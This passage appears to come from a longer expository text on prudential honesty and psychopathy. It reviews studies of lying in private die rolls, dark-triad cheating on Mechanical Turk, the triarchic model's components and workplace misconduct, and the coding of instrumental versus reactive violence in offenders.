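Rearranging gives *d* = (share reporting a win − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Suppose 180 people in a group of 600 (30%) report a win when the chance is one in six. Then *d* is (0.30 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167), or 0.16. About 100 people should win and 500 should lose, so about 80 of the claims are false, which is 16% of the losers. This assumes that the die is fair and that nobody who wins reports a loss.

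The method is much less informative about individuals. Of the 180 people who claimed a win, 100 told the truth, so a claimant is slightly more likely to be honest than not. Someone who admits a loss has turned down money, but perhaps only because the sum was small. Even for groups, the estimate is rough unless the sample is large. With 600 people, the 95% confidence interval around 16% runs from about 12% to 20%, and with 60 people it runs from about 2% to 30%.

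### Which traits go with lying in private

*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies that used private die rolls, coin tosses and similar tasks, with 5,002 responses in total. It estimated that 26% of people were prepared to lie (interval 19% to 34%). Results varied widely between studies. In one, 26.3% of people claimed a win that had a one-in-four chance, which implies that only about 2% were prepared to lie. In another, 74.2% claimed to have won a coin toss, which implies that 48% were prepared to lie.

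If people are sure that nobody can detect a lie, the inequality for the prudent employee implies that they should lie whenever the money is worth more to them than avoiding the guilt. A person with no conscience should therefore always claim the money, yet roughly three-quarters of people would not lie for a payment that was usually €5. Some of them may have doubted that the roll was private. But Heck and colleagues also cite two experiments in which much larger payments hardly changed the share who lied, so people may not be weighing guilt against money as the inequality suggests.

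The best predictor of lying was honesty-humility, the trait that separated sanction-dependent players from steady cooperators in the public goods game. The estimated chance of being willing to lie was 38% for people one standard deviation below the average and 15% for people one standard deviation above it. The link is partly circular, since one of the questionnaire's statements is about stealing a million dollars if one could never get caught. However, all four parts of the trait predicted lying, including modesty, which has no obvious connection with theft.

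Heck and colleagues expected anxious people to lie less, because they might fear consequences even in private. They found good evidence that emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety, made no difference. This makes sense if the tasks removed the fear of getting caught. If so, researchers cannot use private die rolls to identify people who would be honest because of that fear.

A false claim looks more suspicious when a real win is unlikely, so a prudent liar might claim a one-in-six win less readily than a one-in-three win. Heck and colleagues found no sign that people low in honesty-humility did this. But a meta-analysis they cite covered a wider range of odds and found more lying when a real win was more likely.

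Their reanalysis did not include the dark triad. *Dark versus Light Personality Types and Moral Choice* (Dickinson, 2023) reports that dark traits were associated with a higher likelihood of dishonesty in a preregistered study of more than 2,400 people. Researchers have to vary the risk of detection to find out whether this dishonesty depends on it.

### Coin flips with and without a threat

In *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, Jones and Paulhus (2017) report five studies of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, one of which tested for cheating when detection seemed unlikely. They measured personality mainly with the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements for each trait, rated from 1 to 5.

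In the main task, a worker called heads or tails, pressed a button to flip a virtual coin and won a bonus if the call was right. A message said that a glitch made it possible to flip more than once and asked workers to flip only once, to be fair. The researchers had programmed the first two flips to lose and the third to win. The computer recorded every flip, so they knew exactly who had cheated, which they could not have known from a private die roll.

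In Study 1, which involved no threat, 13% of 292 workers flipped again. Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism were all associated with cheating to about the same degree. The traits overlapped so much that none significantly predicted cheating in an analysis that included all three.

In Study 2, Jones and Paulhus randomly assigned 441 workers to see either the same message as before or one warning that the researchers would make random checks and reject the work of anyone who had flipped more than once. Rejections damage a worker's reputation on the site and can make it harder to get more work. The warning lowered the share who cheated from 17% to 10%.

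The table shows how strongly psychopathy and Machiavellianism correlated with cheating in the four studies that offered money.

| Study and situation | Cheated | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: coin flip, no threat | 13% | .23 | .18 |
| 2: coin flip, no threat | 17% | .17 | .21 |
| 2: coin flip, threat of checks | 10% | .15 | .05 |
| 3: coin flip, half the story being mental effort | about 21% | .14 | .13 |
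| 4: false report of winnings | 8% | .24 | .24 |

In the Study 3 row, "mental effort" refers to a video task. Everyone watched the video before flipping the coin, but some workers had to watch it in a tiring way.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy were both associated with cheating without the threat, but only psychopathy was under the threat. Jones and Paulhus conclude that Machiavellian people are prudent enough to hold back when cheating could damage their reputation, while psychopathic people still risk it for a trivial gain.

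Study 3 tested whether Machiavellian restraint depends on self-control. The 501 workers watched a short foreign-language interview, and some had to ignore the subtitles, which takes effort. Machiavellianism was more strongly linked to cheating among those who had made this effort, while the link with psychopathy did not change significantly. If the result is right, a calculating person may become reckless when tired, but other researchers dispute whether such brief efforts weaken self-control. The estimates also imply that Machiavellianism made almost no difference to cheating among workers who did not have to ignore the subtitles. This resembles the result in the high-risk half of Study 2, although Study 3's procedure, as described, included no threat of checks.

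Cheating in Study 4 required an outright lie. Workers played five rounds of a guessing game worth five cents a round, then reported their wins on a separate page. The researchers said they could not link these reports to the game results, but they had arranged for everyone to win exactly once. Of 254 workers, 21 reported more than one win, mostly just one extra. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism predicted these lies equally well, as we would expect if Machiavellian people cheat when they think nobody can check. Study 5, which offered no money for lying, asked 262 people how familiar they were with 90 topics, some of them invented. Only narcissism was clearly linked to overstating familiarity.

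### Did the psychopathic workers ignore the threat?

A threat can reduce cheating even if the link between psychopathy and cheating persists. Suppose a warning cuts cheating from 30% to 15% among people who score high on psychopathy, and from 10% to 5% among low scorers. High scorers still cheat three times as often, but the warning has halved cheating in both groups.

Something like this may have happened in Study 2. The published estimates imply that the warning reduced the odds of cheating by about 40% for a worker with average scores on all three traits, by about a third for a worker one standard deviation higher in psychopathy, and by about three-quarters for a worker one standard deviation higher in Machiavellianism. So the more psychopathic workers seem to have responded to the threat, though slightly less than average, and they cheated more than others with or without it.

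These estimates are imprecise. If the two groups were about the same size, only about 22 people cheated under the threat. The finding that Machiavellian workers responded more than others was only just statistically significant (*p* = .045), and the difference between the two traits' correlations under the threat was not significant (*p* = .08). When Jones and Paulhus considered all three traits together in the high-risk group, even the link with psychopathy was not significant (*p* = .069). The Machiavellian result fits the early transfer experiment but not the larger one in Basel.

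Cheating under the threat may also have been prudent. The gain was about 25 cents, and the warning did not state how many workers the researchers would check. If a rejection costs a worker $5 in future earnings, the break-even chance of detection is 0.25/5.25, or just under 5%. A worker who thought the researchers would check one person in fifty (2%) could therefore expect to gain by flipping again.

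People with psychopathic traits may also underestimate the risk. Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2016), in *Does the Dark Triad of Personality Predict Corrupt Intention?*, asked Chinese adults to imagine a chance to take a bribe with a high risk of punishment. People with higher psychopathy scores were more willing to take it, partly because they thought they would be lucky enough to escape punishment. This belief did not explain the link between Machiavellianism and willingness to take bribes. If this holds for real conduct, better information about the risk might restrain a psychopathic person more than a Machiavellian one. However, the bribes were imaginary, and people who want a bribe may play down the risk to justify taking it.

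The psychopathy scores in Study 2 were also low by a parole board's standards. The average was 2.1 out of 5, and a worker one standard deviation above it scored about 2.75, still below the midpoint of the scale. Jones and Paulhus removed 104 participants for failing attention checks or taking the survey twice, and the people removed may have included some of the most impulsive.

### Cheating in exams and essays

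Students who cheat in exams have more at stake than a few cents. According to *Educational Psychology*, a University of British Columbia page about Paulhus's research, students were more likely to cheat in multiple-choice exams and to plagiarise essays if they were poorly prepared and high in psychopathy. Williams, Nathanson and Paulhus (2010) asked students about their own cheating in one study and checked essays with the plagiarism-detection service Turnitin in another. The second method is more convincing because it does not rely on students to report their cheating honestly. In both studies, psychopathy predicted cheating better than Machiavellianism or narcissism did.

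Neither result shows whether these students ignored the risk, misjudged it or thought it worth taking. Jones and Paulhus cite the same research for the claim that Machiavellian students prefer plagiarism to copying in exams. That choice would be prudent if essays are harder to police than exams, but Turnitin makes copying from existing texts easier to detect.

Jones and Jones (2026), in *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, reviewed 23 studies of the dark triad (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), some of which also measured everyday sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. Psychopathy was most consistently linked to misconduct. The results for Machiavellianism conflict: in several studies, it was the only dark triad trait that still predicted cheating or other misconduct after the researchers adjusted for the others, but in two studies of cheating with AI, it had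 no significant link of its own, while psychopathy and narcissism did.

The most direct evidence of prudence in the review comes from Rundle and colleagues, who asked students why they did not pay other people to do their work. Students higher in Machiavellianism were more likely to give fear of detection as a reason, and those higher in psychopathy were less likely to mention morals and norms. The first result fits the idea that Machiavellian students obey the rule because they fear getting caught. But if they avoid only risky cheating, they should be drawn to AI tools whose use is hard to detect, and the two AI studies do not clearly show this.

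Impulsivity may not explain the link with psychopathy either. Ternes and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that primary psychopathy was more strongly linked to academic misconduct than secondary psychopathy was. Its links with faking and altering data remained after they adjusted for impulsivity. Inventing data takes some planning, so at least part of this dishonesty may be calculated.

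Jones and Jones did not pool the results because the studies measured different things, including attitudes, intentions and past behaviour. Most of the studies relied on students' own reports, and only two controlled for the wish to make a good impression. *The role of personality traits and moral disengagement in academic dishonesty* (Sánchez-García, Cebrián and colleagues, 2026) also used self-reports, from 175 Spanish students, and those with stronger dark traits reported more dishonesty.

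Self-reports can make the link between dark traits and cheating look too weak, because manipulative students may hide their cheating, or too strong, because students who feel no shame may admit to cheating that others conceal. Observed cheating avoids both problems, but it usually covers one task on one day, while a survey can ask about years of conduct. An admission of cheating is stronger evidence than a denial, just as a selfish choice in the games is stronger evidence than a generous one.

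### Varying supervision fairly

An employer can run a fairer and more informative test than a coin flip. Suppose each employee has their own till. The employer could count every till nightly in some weeks and on only one night in the others, choose the weeks at random, and tell staff which weeks are which. At the end of the quarter, the employer could compare all the receipts and cash to see whether money had gone missing in the lightly checked weeks. Staff should know from the start that the amount of checking will vary and that the employer may examine old records. This warning makes the test less sensitive, since a careful thief will allow for the later comparison, but it means the employer does not have to lie to anyone.

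The same rules should apply to everyone, and the employer should not leave extra money out to see who takes it. A parole board has to be even more careful. It could vary how often an officer checks a curfew, but it should not reduce a former victim's protection to see what happens.

If this person behaves better in the closely checked weeks, that would suggest supervision affects their conduct. It affects most people's conduct, so the useful comparison is with colleagues on the same schedule.

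Someone who steals in both kinds of week may be reckless, or may think the nightly count is easy to fool. Someone who steals in neither may care about the rule, but they may also have doubted that supervision had really weakened or thought the money wasn't worth taking. Asking people how likely they thought they were to be caught can help separate these explanations, though a prudent thief has reason to lie about that too.

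The test must also include enough opportunities to cheat. Twenty lightly checked nights without a theft cannot rule out occasional stealing, because a person who steals on 14% of such nights still has about a 5% chance of stealing on none of the 20.

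## Separating boldness, meanness and disinhibition

A total psychopathy score adds together traits that should affect the decision to steal in different ways, so two employees with the same score could react differently when their employer checks the tills less often. One might steal only in the lightly checked weeks, while the other might steal in any week when cash was within reach.

### The triarchic model

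Patrick, Fowles and Krueger proposed the triarchic model in 2009 to reconcile competing descriptions of psychopathy. Its first component, boldness, combines social dominance, calm under pressure and a taste for adventure. The second, meanness, covers callousness, exploitation of others and a lack of close attachments. The third, disinhibition, is poor control of impulses and emotions. According to *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, boldness is linked to weaker bodily reactions to threat, and disinhibition to weaknesses in the brain systems that hold back responses. Meanness may reflect a limited capacity to bond with other people.

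Researchers usually measure boldness, meanness and disinhibition with the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a 58-statement questionnaire, but they can also calculate them from other inventories. Boldness is almost the same as Fearless Dominance on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The two correlate at about .80 to .90 (Weiss, Crowe and colleagues, 2021, *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*).

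Disinhibition corresponds roughly to Factor 2 of the PCL-R, and meanness mainly to Factor 1. Boldness has a weaker connection with the PCL-R. In *Of Boldness and Badness*, Neo, Sellbom and colleagues (2016) note that only the interpersonal facet of Factor 1 reflects boldness more than trivially. A timid prisoner can therefore score above 30 on the PCL-R.

### What the incentive calculation predicts

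In the till example, stealing is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL* + *c*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *g* the gain, *L* the loss if detected and *c* the discomfort of guilt.

Meanness should reduce *c*. Guilt matters most when detection is unlikely, since there may be nothing else to keep a person honest. Mean people should therefore break more rules than others when supervision is weak, but behave much like everyone else when the threat of sanctions is strong.

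Disinhibition should reduce the weight a person gives to *L* when the loss comes later. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* lists poor foresight, impatience and a failure to plan among the features of disinhibition. Disinhibited people should break rules even under close supervision if the punishment is slow, and often for very little gain. They should also use more drugs and alcohol, which give pleasure now and do most of their harm later. Meanness should have less effect on substance use, because using drugs or alcohol need not hurt anyone else.

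Boldness should matter only if a threat has to frighten people to restrain them. Suppose a bold person gives the loss only a fraction *w* of its usual weight. Leaving guilt aside, the break-even chance of detection becomes *g*/(*g* + *wL*). With a gain of 100, a loss of 400 and a *w* of one half, the employer would have to catch a third of thefts instead of a fifth. But Osumi's callous students took a threat into account without any sign of anxiety. If bold people can do the same, *w* stays at 1 and boldness doesn't change the break-even chance.

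The inequality also implies that meanness and disinhibition can be much worse together than either is alone. Suppose a theft brings 70 on average, the chance of detection is 0.3, detection leads to a delayed loss of 400, and guilt is equivalent to a loss of 60. The expected loss is then 180. It falls to 120 for someone who feels no guilt, and to 90 for someone who feels guilt but treats the delayed loss as if it were 100. In both cases it still exceeds the gain. For someone with both traits, the expected loss is only 30, so the theft is worthwhile.

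### Links with antisocial behaviour and substance use

Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019) pooled the research on all three components in *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*. Meanness and disinhibition had robust links with externalising problems, which include antisocial acts, aggression and substance misuse. Boldness had only small links with these problems and was more closely related to signs of good adjustment.

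Weiss and colleagues used the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to study 1,701 Americans who were in prison or in court-ordered drug treatment. Fearless Dominance correlated at −.08 with antisocial behaviour and −.19 with substance use, so bolder offenders reported slightly fewer problems. Self-Centered Impulsivity correlated at .64 with antisocial behaviour, which amounts to about 41% of the variation. This link was steeper among people high in Self-Centered Impulsivity.

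That .64 probably overstates how well impulsivity predicts conduct. Weiss and colleagues measured antisocial behaviour with questionnaires and interviews, so participants described both their own traits and their own past behaviour. The researchers also had arrest records for 1,087 participants, covering an average of just over two years. Neither trait significantly predicted how often these people were arrested, for violence or for offences in general.

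Self-Centered Impulsivity also combines impulsiveness with a willingness to exploit others, so it cannot separate the effects of disinhibition from those of meanness. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* examined the three components separately. Disinhibition predicted both substance use and antisocial behaviour, as the incentive calculation suggests, and meanness predicted neither. Boldness predicted more of both, which conflicts with the results from offenders and may mean that boldness has different effects in different groups. Bold people may fear consequences less but also have less distress to escape through drink or drugs, and the balance between these two effects could vary.

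Meanness and disinhibition overlap so much that it is hard to say how much meanness matters on its own. The two correlated at .53 in *As Far as the Eye Can See*, a study of how people's pupils respond to emotional stimuli, and Sleep and colleagues found that the two scales did not separate well. Collison, Lynam and Miller (2019), in *Examining the Factor Structure and Validity of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, report that people's answers to triarchic questionnaires do not fall neatly into three groups. When a study finds that disinhibition predicts misconduct and meanness does not, this may be partly because the influence the two traits share was statistically attributed to disinhibition.

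### Does boldness belong to psychopathy?

Psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. Those who think it is point to Cleckley and Lykken, who both treated a calm and fearless manner as central. Some of them, like Cleckley, do not define psychopathy by crime, so they think a trait can be part of it without predicting crime. Boldness correlates with several well-established psychopathy questionnaires, but only weakly with the PCL-R.

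The critics, including Miller and Lynam in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, think a trait belongs in a disorder only if it causes harm. They would therefore follow old clinical descriptions only where these identify harmful traits. Weiss and colleagues summarise evidence linking boldness to emotional stability, sociability, successful leadership and even heroic altruism. Experts also tend to describe a healthy personality as bold.

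Part of this dispute is about what the word "psychopathy" should mean, and evidence about conduct cannot settle that. But the definition affects assessment scores. If boldness counts towards the total, confidence and calm will raise a person's score even though they are weak predictors of rule-breaking.

Defenders also argue that boldness may hide the other traits by making a callous or reckless person seem steady and likeable. This argument matters more to a parole board, which could underestimate the risk as a result. A charming employee could likewise escape suspicion. In the inequality, boldness would lower the actual chance of detection, whether or not it changed how the threat felt. Weiss and colleagues say that researchers have hardly tested this idea. It could explain why bold people have few recorded offences, but it does not easily explain why bold offenders also reported slightly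 less antisocial behaviour when asked in confidence or by questionnaire.

### Does boldness matter in combination?

The other main reply to the critics is that boldness does harm when combined with certain other traits. A bold person with good self-control might become a firefighter, while someone just as bold but impulsive and selfish might turn to crime. If so, boldness should be associated with more misconduct among people high in Self-Centered Impulsivity, even if it makes no difference on average.

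Weiss and colleagues tested this on antisocial behaviour, substance use, arrests for any offence and arrests for violence, and found no significant interaction for any of the four. They estimated from simulations that the study had a 96% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect, so the null result is good evidence against the general version of the claim. They also tested whether boldness becomes harmful only at very high levels and found that it did not, though this test was less sensitive for arrests.

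A narrower version may still be true. Earlier studies had linked boldness to treatment failure, sexually predatory attitudes and predatory aggression among people high in Self-Centered Impulsivity. *Synergistic Effects between Triarchic Psychopathy Constructs and Diverse Forms of Antisocial Behavior* (Duvall, 2024) found that, among 147 students, boldness and meanness together predicted hostile acts towards other people but not crime. Most of these results concern using or dominating people face to face, where confidence is an advantage. However, researchers have tested many combinations of traits and outcomes, mostly with null results, and a few positive results could easily arise by chance.

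### Misconduct at work

Workplace studies are a useful check on results from prisons, because most employees have something to lose. A meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2012) found a correlation of only .06 between overall psychopathy scores and counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft, sabotage and unexplained absence. A newer meta-analysis, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also found more of this behaviour among people with stronger psychopathic traits. The weak early correlation would make sense if the overall scores combined components with very different effects.

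Neo and colleagues looked at the components separately. They recruited 343 adults through Mechanical Turk, most of them employed, and asked about their personalities and their conduct at work. Participants also judged four imaginary dilemmas, including one in which a manager could save the company money by dumping toxic waste in a river and another in which a shareholder could sell shares using inside information. The table shows how each component correlated with the results. The correlations are corrected for measurement error, which makes them larger than the raw correlations.

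| Outcome | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterproductive behaviour at work | .03 | .42 | .61 |
| Ethical choices in the dilemmas | −.19 | −.77 | −.73 |
| Liking for teamwork | .47 | −.09 | −.27 |

When Neo and colleagues controlled for the overlap between components, only disinhibition still predicted counterproductive behaviour, and only meanness still predicted unethical choices in the dilemmas. This fits the incentive calculation rather well. A written dilemma gives people time to think, so their answers depend less on impulsiveness than on how much they mind the harm. Skipping a shift or snapping at a colleague takes no planning, so impulsiveness matters more there. But meanness and disinhibition correlated at .82 in this sample, so it is uncertain which trait predicts which outcome. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by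 saying they would dump the waste.

As the calculation also predicted, the link between disinhibition and counterproductive behaviour was stronger among meaner people. Neo and colleagues had expected boldness to strengthen this link too, but found no significant effect. The sample was too small to rule one out, since the combination of boldness and disinhibition explained a further 4% of the variation, compared with 3% for meanness and disinhibition.

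That study relied on self-reports. In *Trait psychopathy, task performance, and counterproductive work behavior directed toward the organization*, Blickle and Schütte (2017) instead asked two co-workers to rate the conduct of each of 161 German employees. The ratings covered acts such as taking property, ignoring instructions and passing on confidential information. This misconduct correlated at .34 with Self-Centered Impulsivity but only .05 with Fearless Dominance. Its correlation with Coldheartedness, the part of the inventory that measures lack of feeling for others, was .09, which was not significant. Cold employees may have behaved decently, or they may have misbehaved only where their colleagues couldn't see, as prudent people without a conscience would.

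Bolder employees behaved worse if they had little education or little skill at winning people over. In each of these groups, an increase of one standard deviation in Fearless Dominance went with about a third of a standard deviation more misconduct. Fearless Dominance made no significant difference among better educated or more skilful employees. Blickle and Schütte think education and social skill show that a person has learned to direct their boldness toward acceptable goals.

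Another possible explanation is that skilful employees are better at hiding what they do. The employees had also chosen the colleagues who rated them. Blickle and Schütte call for longer studies to find out whether bold people use their social skill to deceive. Their study also did not test whether boldness is dangerous in combination with other psychopathic traits, because education and charm are not among those traits.

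The workplace may also influence what these traits lead to. Wnuk (2025), in *The Indirect Relationship Between Religious Practices and Egoism at Work*, surveyed 434 Polish employees about an attitude that includes following rules only when they bring a tangible benefit, which is close to prudential compliance. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism were both more strongly linked to this attitude among employees who thought their workplace encouraged self-interest. An employer who rewards results however they are achieved may therefore remove one of the reasons such people have to follow the rules. However, selfish people may be quicker to describe their workplace as selfish. Wnuk also used a single psychopathy score, so the survey cannot show whether boldness, meanness or disinhibition was involved.

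### Two employees with the same total

Vera and Tom are imaginary employees who both score 70 on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure. The averages and standard deviations in the table come from *As Far as the Eye Can See*.

| Component | Average (standard deviation) | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 29.4 (8.7) | 40 | 25 |
| Meanness | 12.6 (8.5) | 21 | 15 |
| Disinhibition | 14.2 (7.5) | 9 | 30 |
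| Total | 56.2 | 70 | 70 |

Vera is bold and fairly mean, with good self-control. Tom is a little timid and close to average in meanness, but very disinhibited. Suppose each could steal 100 from a till, and a thief who is caught loses a job worth 400 about three months later. Vera would feel little guilt, equivalent to losing 10, and would count the lost job at its full 400. Tom would feel guilt equivalent to losing 30, but losing the job three months later would feel to him like losing only 100.

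If the chance of detection is 0.3, a theft brings 70 on average. For Vera the drawbacks come to 130, so she leaves the money alone. For Tom they come to only 60, so he takes it. When the employer cuts back on checks and the chance falls to 0.05, the theft brings 95, and the drawbacks fall to 30 for Vera and 35 for Tom. Now both of them steal, so the cut in checks has changed only Vera's conduct.

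The result depends on the figures. If Tom's guilt were worth between 40 and 90, he too would be honest under close checks and steal under light ones. With more guilt than that, he would not steal in either case, at least when he stopped to think. If boldness halved the weight Vera gives to dismissal, her expected loss from stealing would equal her gain even under close checks, and she might steal then as well. The evidence on boldness gives little reason to expect this.

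The speed of the sanction matters more. If the employer checked closely and dismissed thieves on the same day, Tom would leave the money alone, like the impatient employee in the earlier example of delayed dismissal. But he would then depend on supervision as much as Vera does, and would steal once the checks became rare. Speed makes little difference to Vera, and the employer has to keep the chance of detection high.

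None of the workplace studies varied supervision, so this comparison is only a prediction. It fits the results of the earlier games. Callous students took more when nobody could respond, and disinhibited players stopped cooperating more often in *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?*.

If the prediction is right, an employer can learn more about Tom than about Vera from a year of good conduct under close but slow supervision. Tom would probably have broken a rule if he were as impulsive as his score suggests, so a clean record is a reason to think better of him. Vera would have kept a clean record whether or not she meant to steal once the checks stopped.

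## Telling planned aggression from reactive aggression

People steal from a till to get money, but they hit one another for many reasons. Someone who beats up a debtor to recover a loan should be less willing to do it if the likely penalty outweighs the loan, but someone who lashes out at an insult may not think about the penalty until the fight is over. The threat of punishment should therefore restrain much of the violence of people with strong psychopathic traits if that violence is mostly calculated, and much less of it if it consists mostly of outbursts.

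Instrumental aggression is harming someone as a means to something else, such as money, drugs or power. Reactive aggression is an angry or frightened response to a provocation, threat or frustration. In *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders*, Felthous, McCoy and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish premeditated aggression, which is controlled and self-serving, from impulsive aggression, which is easily triggered and which the person may regret afterwards.

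Anger changes the incentive calculation. Suppose a calm person would gain 20 by hitting back undetected but lose 400 if detected. The break-even chance of detection is 20/420, or just under 0.05, so even a small risk should hold them back. If rage makes hitting back feel worth 1,000 for half a minute, the break-even chance rises to 1,000/1,400, or 0.71. A guard standing beside them might still prevent the blow, but the prospect of an investigation next week probably won't. The calculation also assumes that an enraged person considers the loss at all.

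### How raters code a violent act

The psychologist Dewey Cornell devised a coding sheet for violent incidents. In *Psychopathic Predators*, Camp, Skeem and colleagues (2013) used it to rate the three most serious fights that each of 158 male prisoners could remember. Their raters interviewed the men, read their files, and scored each fight for its goal, the provocation, the amount of planning, the attacker's emotional arousal, the severity, the attacker's relationship with the victim and any intoxication. They then gave each fight an overall rating from 1 (clearly reactive) to 4 (clearly instrumental).

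Many incidents are hard to classify as planned or reactive. In an invented example, Dan has lent 300 to a former housemate. He goes to the man's flat with a hammer in his bag, on an evening when he knows the man will be alone, and demands the money. The man laughs and calls him pathetic. Dan hits him several times, shouting, then takes his wallet and leaves.

| Question for the rater | Evidence | Points towards |
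|---|---|---|
| Did Dan want something besides hurting the man? | He came for money and took the wallet | Instrumental |
| Did the man provoke him? | The insult came just before the first blow | Reactive |
| Had he planned it? | He brought a hammer and chose the evening | Instrumental |
| How angry was he? | He shouted and kept hitting | Reactive |

A rater would probably give this a 3 (primarily instrumental) because the violence grew out of an attempt to get money. If Dan had come unarmed for a drink, fought over the insult and taken the wallet as an afterthought, the rater would be more likely to give it a 2.

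The overall rating does not show which of Dan's decisions a threat could have changed. Fear of arrest might have kept him at home or made him leave the hammer there, but it probably could not have stopped him in the seconds after the insult. An assessor will therefore learn more by examining each decision than by labelling the whole incident.

An attacker can also have a goal without a plan. In Camp and colleagues' sample, 27% of the fights were primarily or clearly instrumental, yet the average planning score was 1.28, close to the bottom of the scale. A man who sees a wallet and takes it by force has a reason to consider the consequences but only a few seconds to do it. An instrumental motive is therefore weaker evidence than planning that the threat of punishment would have influenced him.

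### Killings for gain and killings in anger

Violent offenders often have a history of both kinds of aggression. Cornell and colleagues (1996), in *Psychopathy in Instrumental and Reactive Violent Offenders*, therefore compared offenders who had committed at least one instrumental act with offenders whose violence had all been reactive. The first group scored higher on the PCL-R.

This comparison has a weakness, because people with longer records have had more chances to commit at least one instrumental act. If every violent act had a 27% chance of being instrumental, whoever committed it, someone with five violent acts would have a 79% chance of landing in the instrumental group, compared with 27% for someone with one. A long criminal record also raises a person's PCL-R score, so psychopathic offenders could be over-represented in the instrumental group without being any more inclined to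 use violence as a means. Camp and colleagues make a similar argument.

Researchers can avoid this problem by rating one crime per person. Woodworth and Porter did so in 2002 with 125 people imprisoned for homicide in Canada. Their four-point scale runs from 1 (purely instrumental) to 4 (purely reactive), the reverse of Cornell's. By their ratings, 93.3% of the psychopathic offenders had committed a primarily instrumental homicide, compared with 48.4% of the others. They had expected the psychopathic offenders to commit both types, but found very few reactive killings among them.

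In *I'm Sorry I did it . . . but He Started it*, the same researchers (Porter and Woodworth, 2006) report a similar result from 50 other Canadian prisoners. According to the official files, eight of the nine men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R had committed a primarily instrumental homicide, compared with 42% of the rest. Factor 1 was linked to instrumentality after adjusting for Factor 2, but Factor 2 had no separate link to it.

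A killing can count as "primarily instrumental", however, even if it was not planned. Porter and Woodworth's example of a mixed case is a bank robber who becomes agitated and kills a teller when the teller picks up a telephone. They would give this a 2, which counts as primarily instrumental. The averages they published imply that only three of the nine psychopathic men received a 1. Five received a 2, and one had committed a purely reactive killing. They describe these men's homicides as almost always premeditated, with no substantial reactive component, which goes further than their ratings support.

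Homicide may also be a poor guide to other violence. Porter and Woodworth describe a 1987 study of violent crime in general by Williamson, Hare and Wong, in which material gain motivated 45.2% of psychopathic offenders' crimes and 14.6% of other offenders'. Strong emotion preceded 2.4% of the psychopathic offenders' crimes and 31.7% of the others'. This supports the view that psychopathic violence is unusually cold, but most of the psychopathic men's violent acts had no instrumental goal.

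### What the pooled evidence shows

Blais, Solodukhin and Forth (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis Exploring the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Instrumental Versus Reactive Violence*, pooled 53 studies with 8,753 people. Psychopathy was moderately linked to both instrumental and reactive violence, and the results did not support the common view that the link with instrumental violence is stronger. People with high psychopathy scores are therefore more likely than others both to use violence for gain and to lash out.

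Some evidence suggested that the interpersonal facet of the PCL-R, which covers traits such as grandiosity and manipulation, was more important for instrumental violence, while Factor 2 was more important for reactive violence. The lifestyle facet, part of Factor 2, appeared to matter for both. This roughly fits the earlier prediction that poor impulse control makes people less responsive to delayed sanctions.

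Blais and colleagues found weaker links in studies that used clinical ratings such as the PCL-R than in those that used questionnaires or reports from people who knew the person. This may be because people who describe both their own personality and aggression give consistent answers. Parole boards usually rely on clinical ratings, so they should expect the weaker links.

Later research has not settled which traits go with planning. *A Link between Psychopathy Affect and Instrumentality in Homicide*, by Sohn, Raine and colleagues, compared 130 planned, 103 mixed and 219 reactive homicides in South Korea. Offenders who had planned their killings scored higher than reactive killers on the affective facet, which covers lack of remorse and empathy. The interpersonal facet made no significant difference. But the average PCL-R score was only 12.3, and the four facets together did little to distinguish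 the groups. Felthous and colleagues describe a Portuguese study in which about 72% of the 96 prisoners with antisocial personality disorder were mainly impulsive in their aggression. The impulsive group had lower Factor 1 scores than the premeditated group, but the two groups scored about the same on a general impulsivity questionnaire, so an assessor can't assume that someone who seems impulsive in daily life never plans an attack.

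The older view also appears in recent reviews. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* (Rada, 2026) describes psychopathy as consistently associated with instrumental violence. That is compatible with the meta-analysis unless readers take it to mean that reactive violence is less typical. Rada did not pool results or formally assess study quality, so the review gives no reason to prefer the older view to Blais and colleagues' conclusion.

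### Biased raters and self-serving accounts

A rater who knows that an offender has been labelled a psychopath may see planning where there was little. Knowing that a crime was planned can also bias the psychopathy score, because the PCL-R's scoring guidance for Factor 1 mentions cold-blooded murder and schemes for personal gain. A planned killing could therefore raise the score that is supposed to explain it.

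In Porter and Woodworth's study, the people who coded the homicides did not know the men's PCL-R scores, and when a second rater rescored the PCL-R for a small number of files with the homicide details removed, the scores hardly changed. Camp and colleagues went further, using one team to score psychopathy and another to assess violence about three months later. Total PCL-R scores still correlated with instrumental violence, though only at .23. After adjusting for the overlap between the factors, Factor 2 accounted for the link. Men with high Factor 2 scores were more likely to have fought for material gain, while Factor 1 was associated mainly with being less likely to fight out of fear.

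Camp and colleagues conclude that instrumental violence may reflect a criminal way of life more than coldness. A man who often robs people or sells drugs will sometimes use force in the process, whatever he feels about his victims. If so, a planned assault doesn't prove that the attacker lacks empathy.

However, their raters relied partly on what the men said about their own fights, and offenders tend to describe their violence as more reactive than it was. Porter and Woodworth compared men's accounts of their homicides with official reports based on police, witness and court evidence. About 62% of the men made the killing sound more reactive than it appeared in the report, and none made it sound more instrumental. These men had little to gain, since they had already been convicted and were speaking in confidence. Men hoping for parole have far more reason to say that the victim started it.

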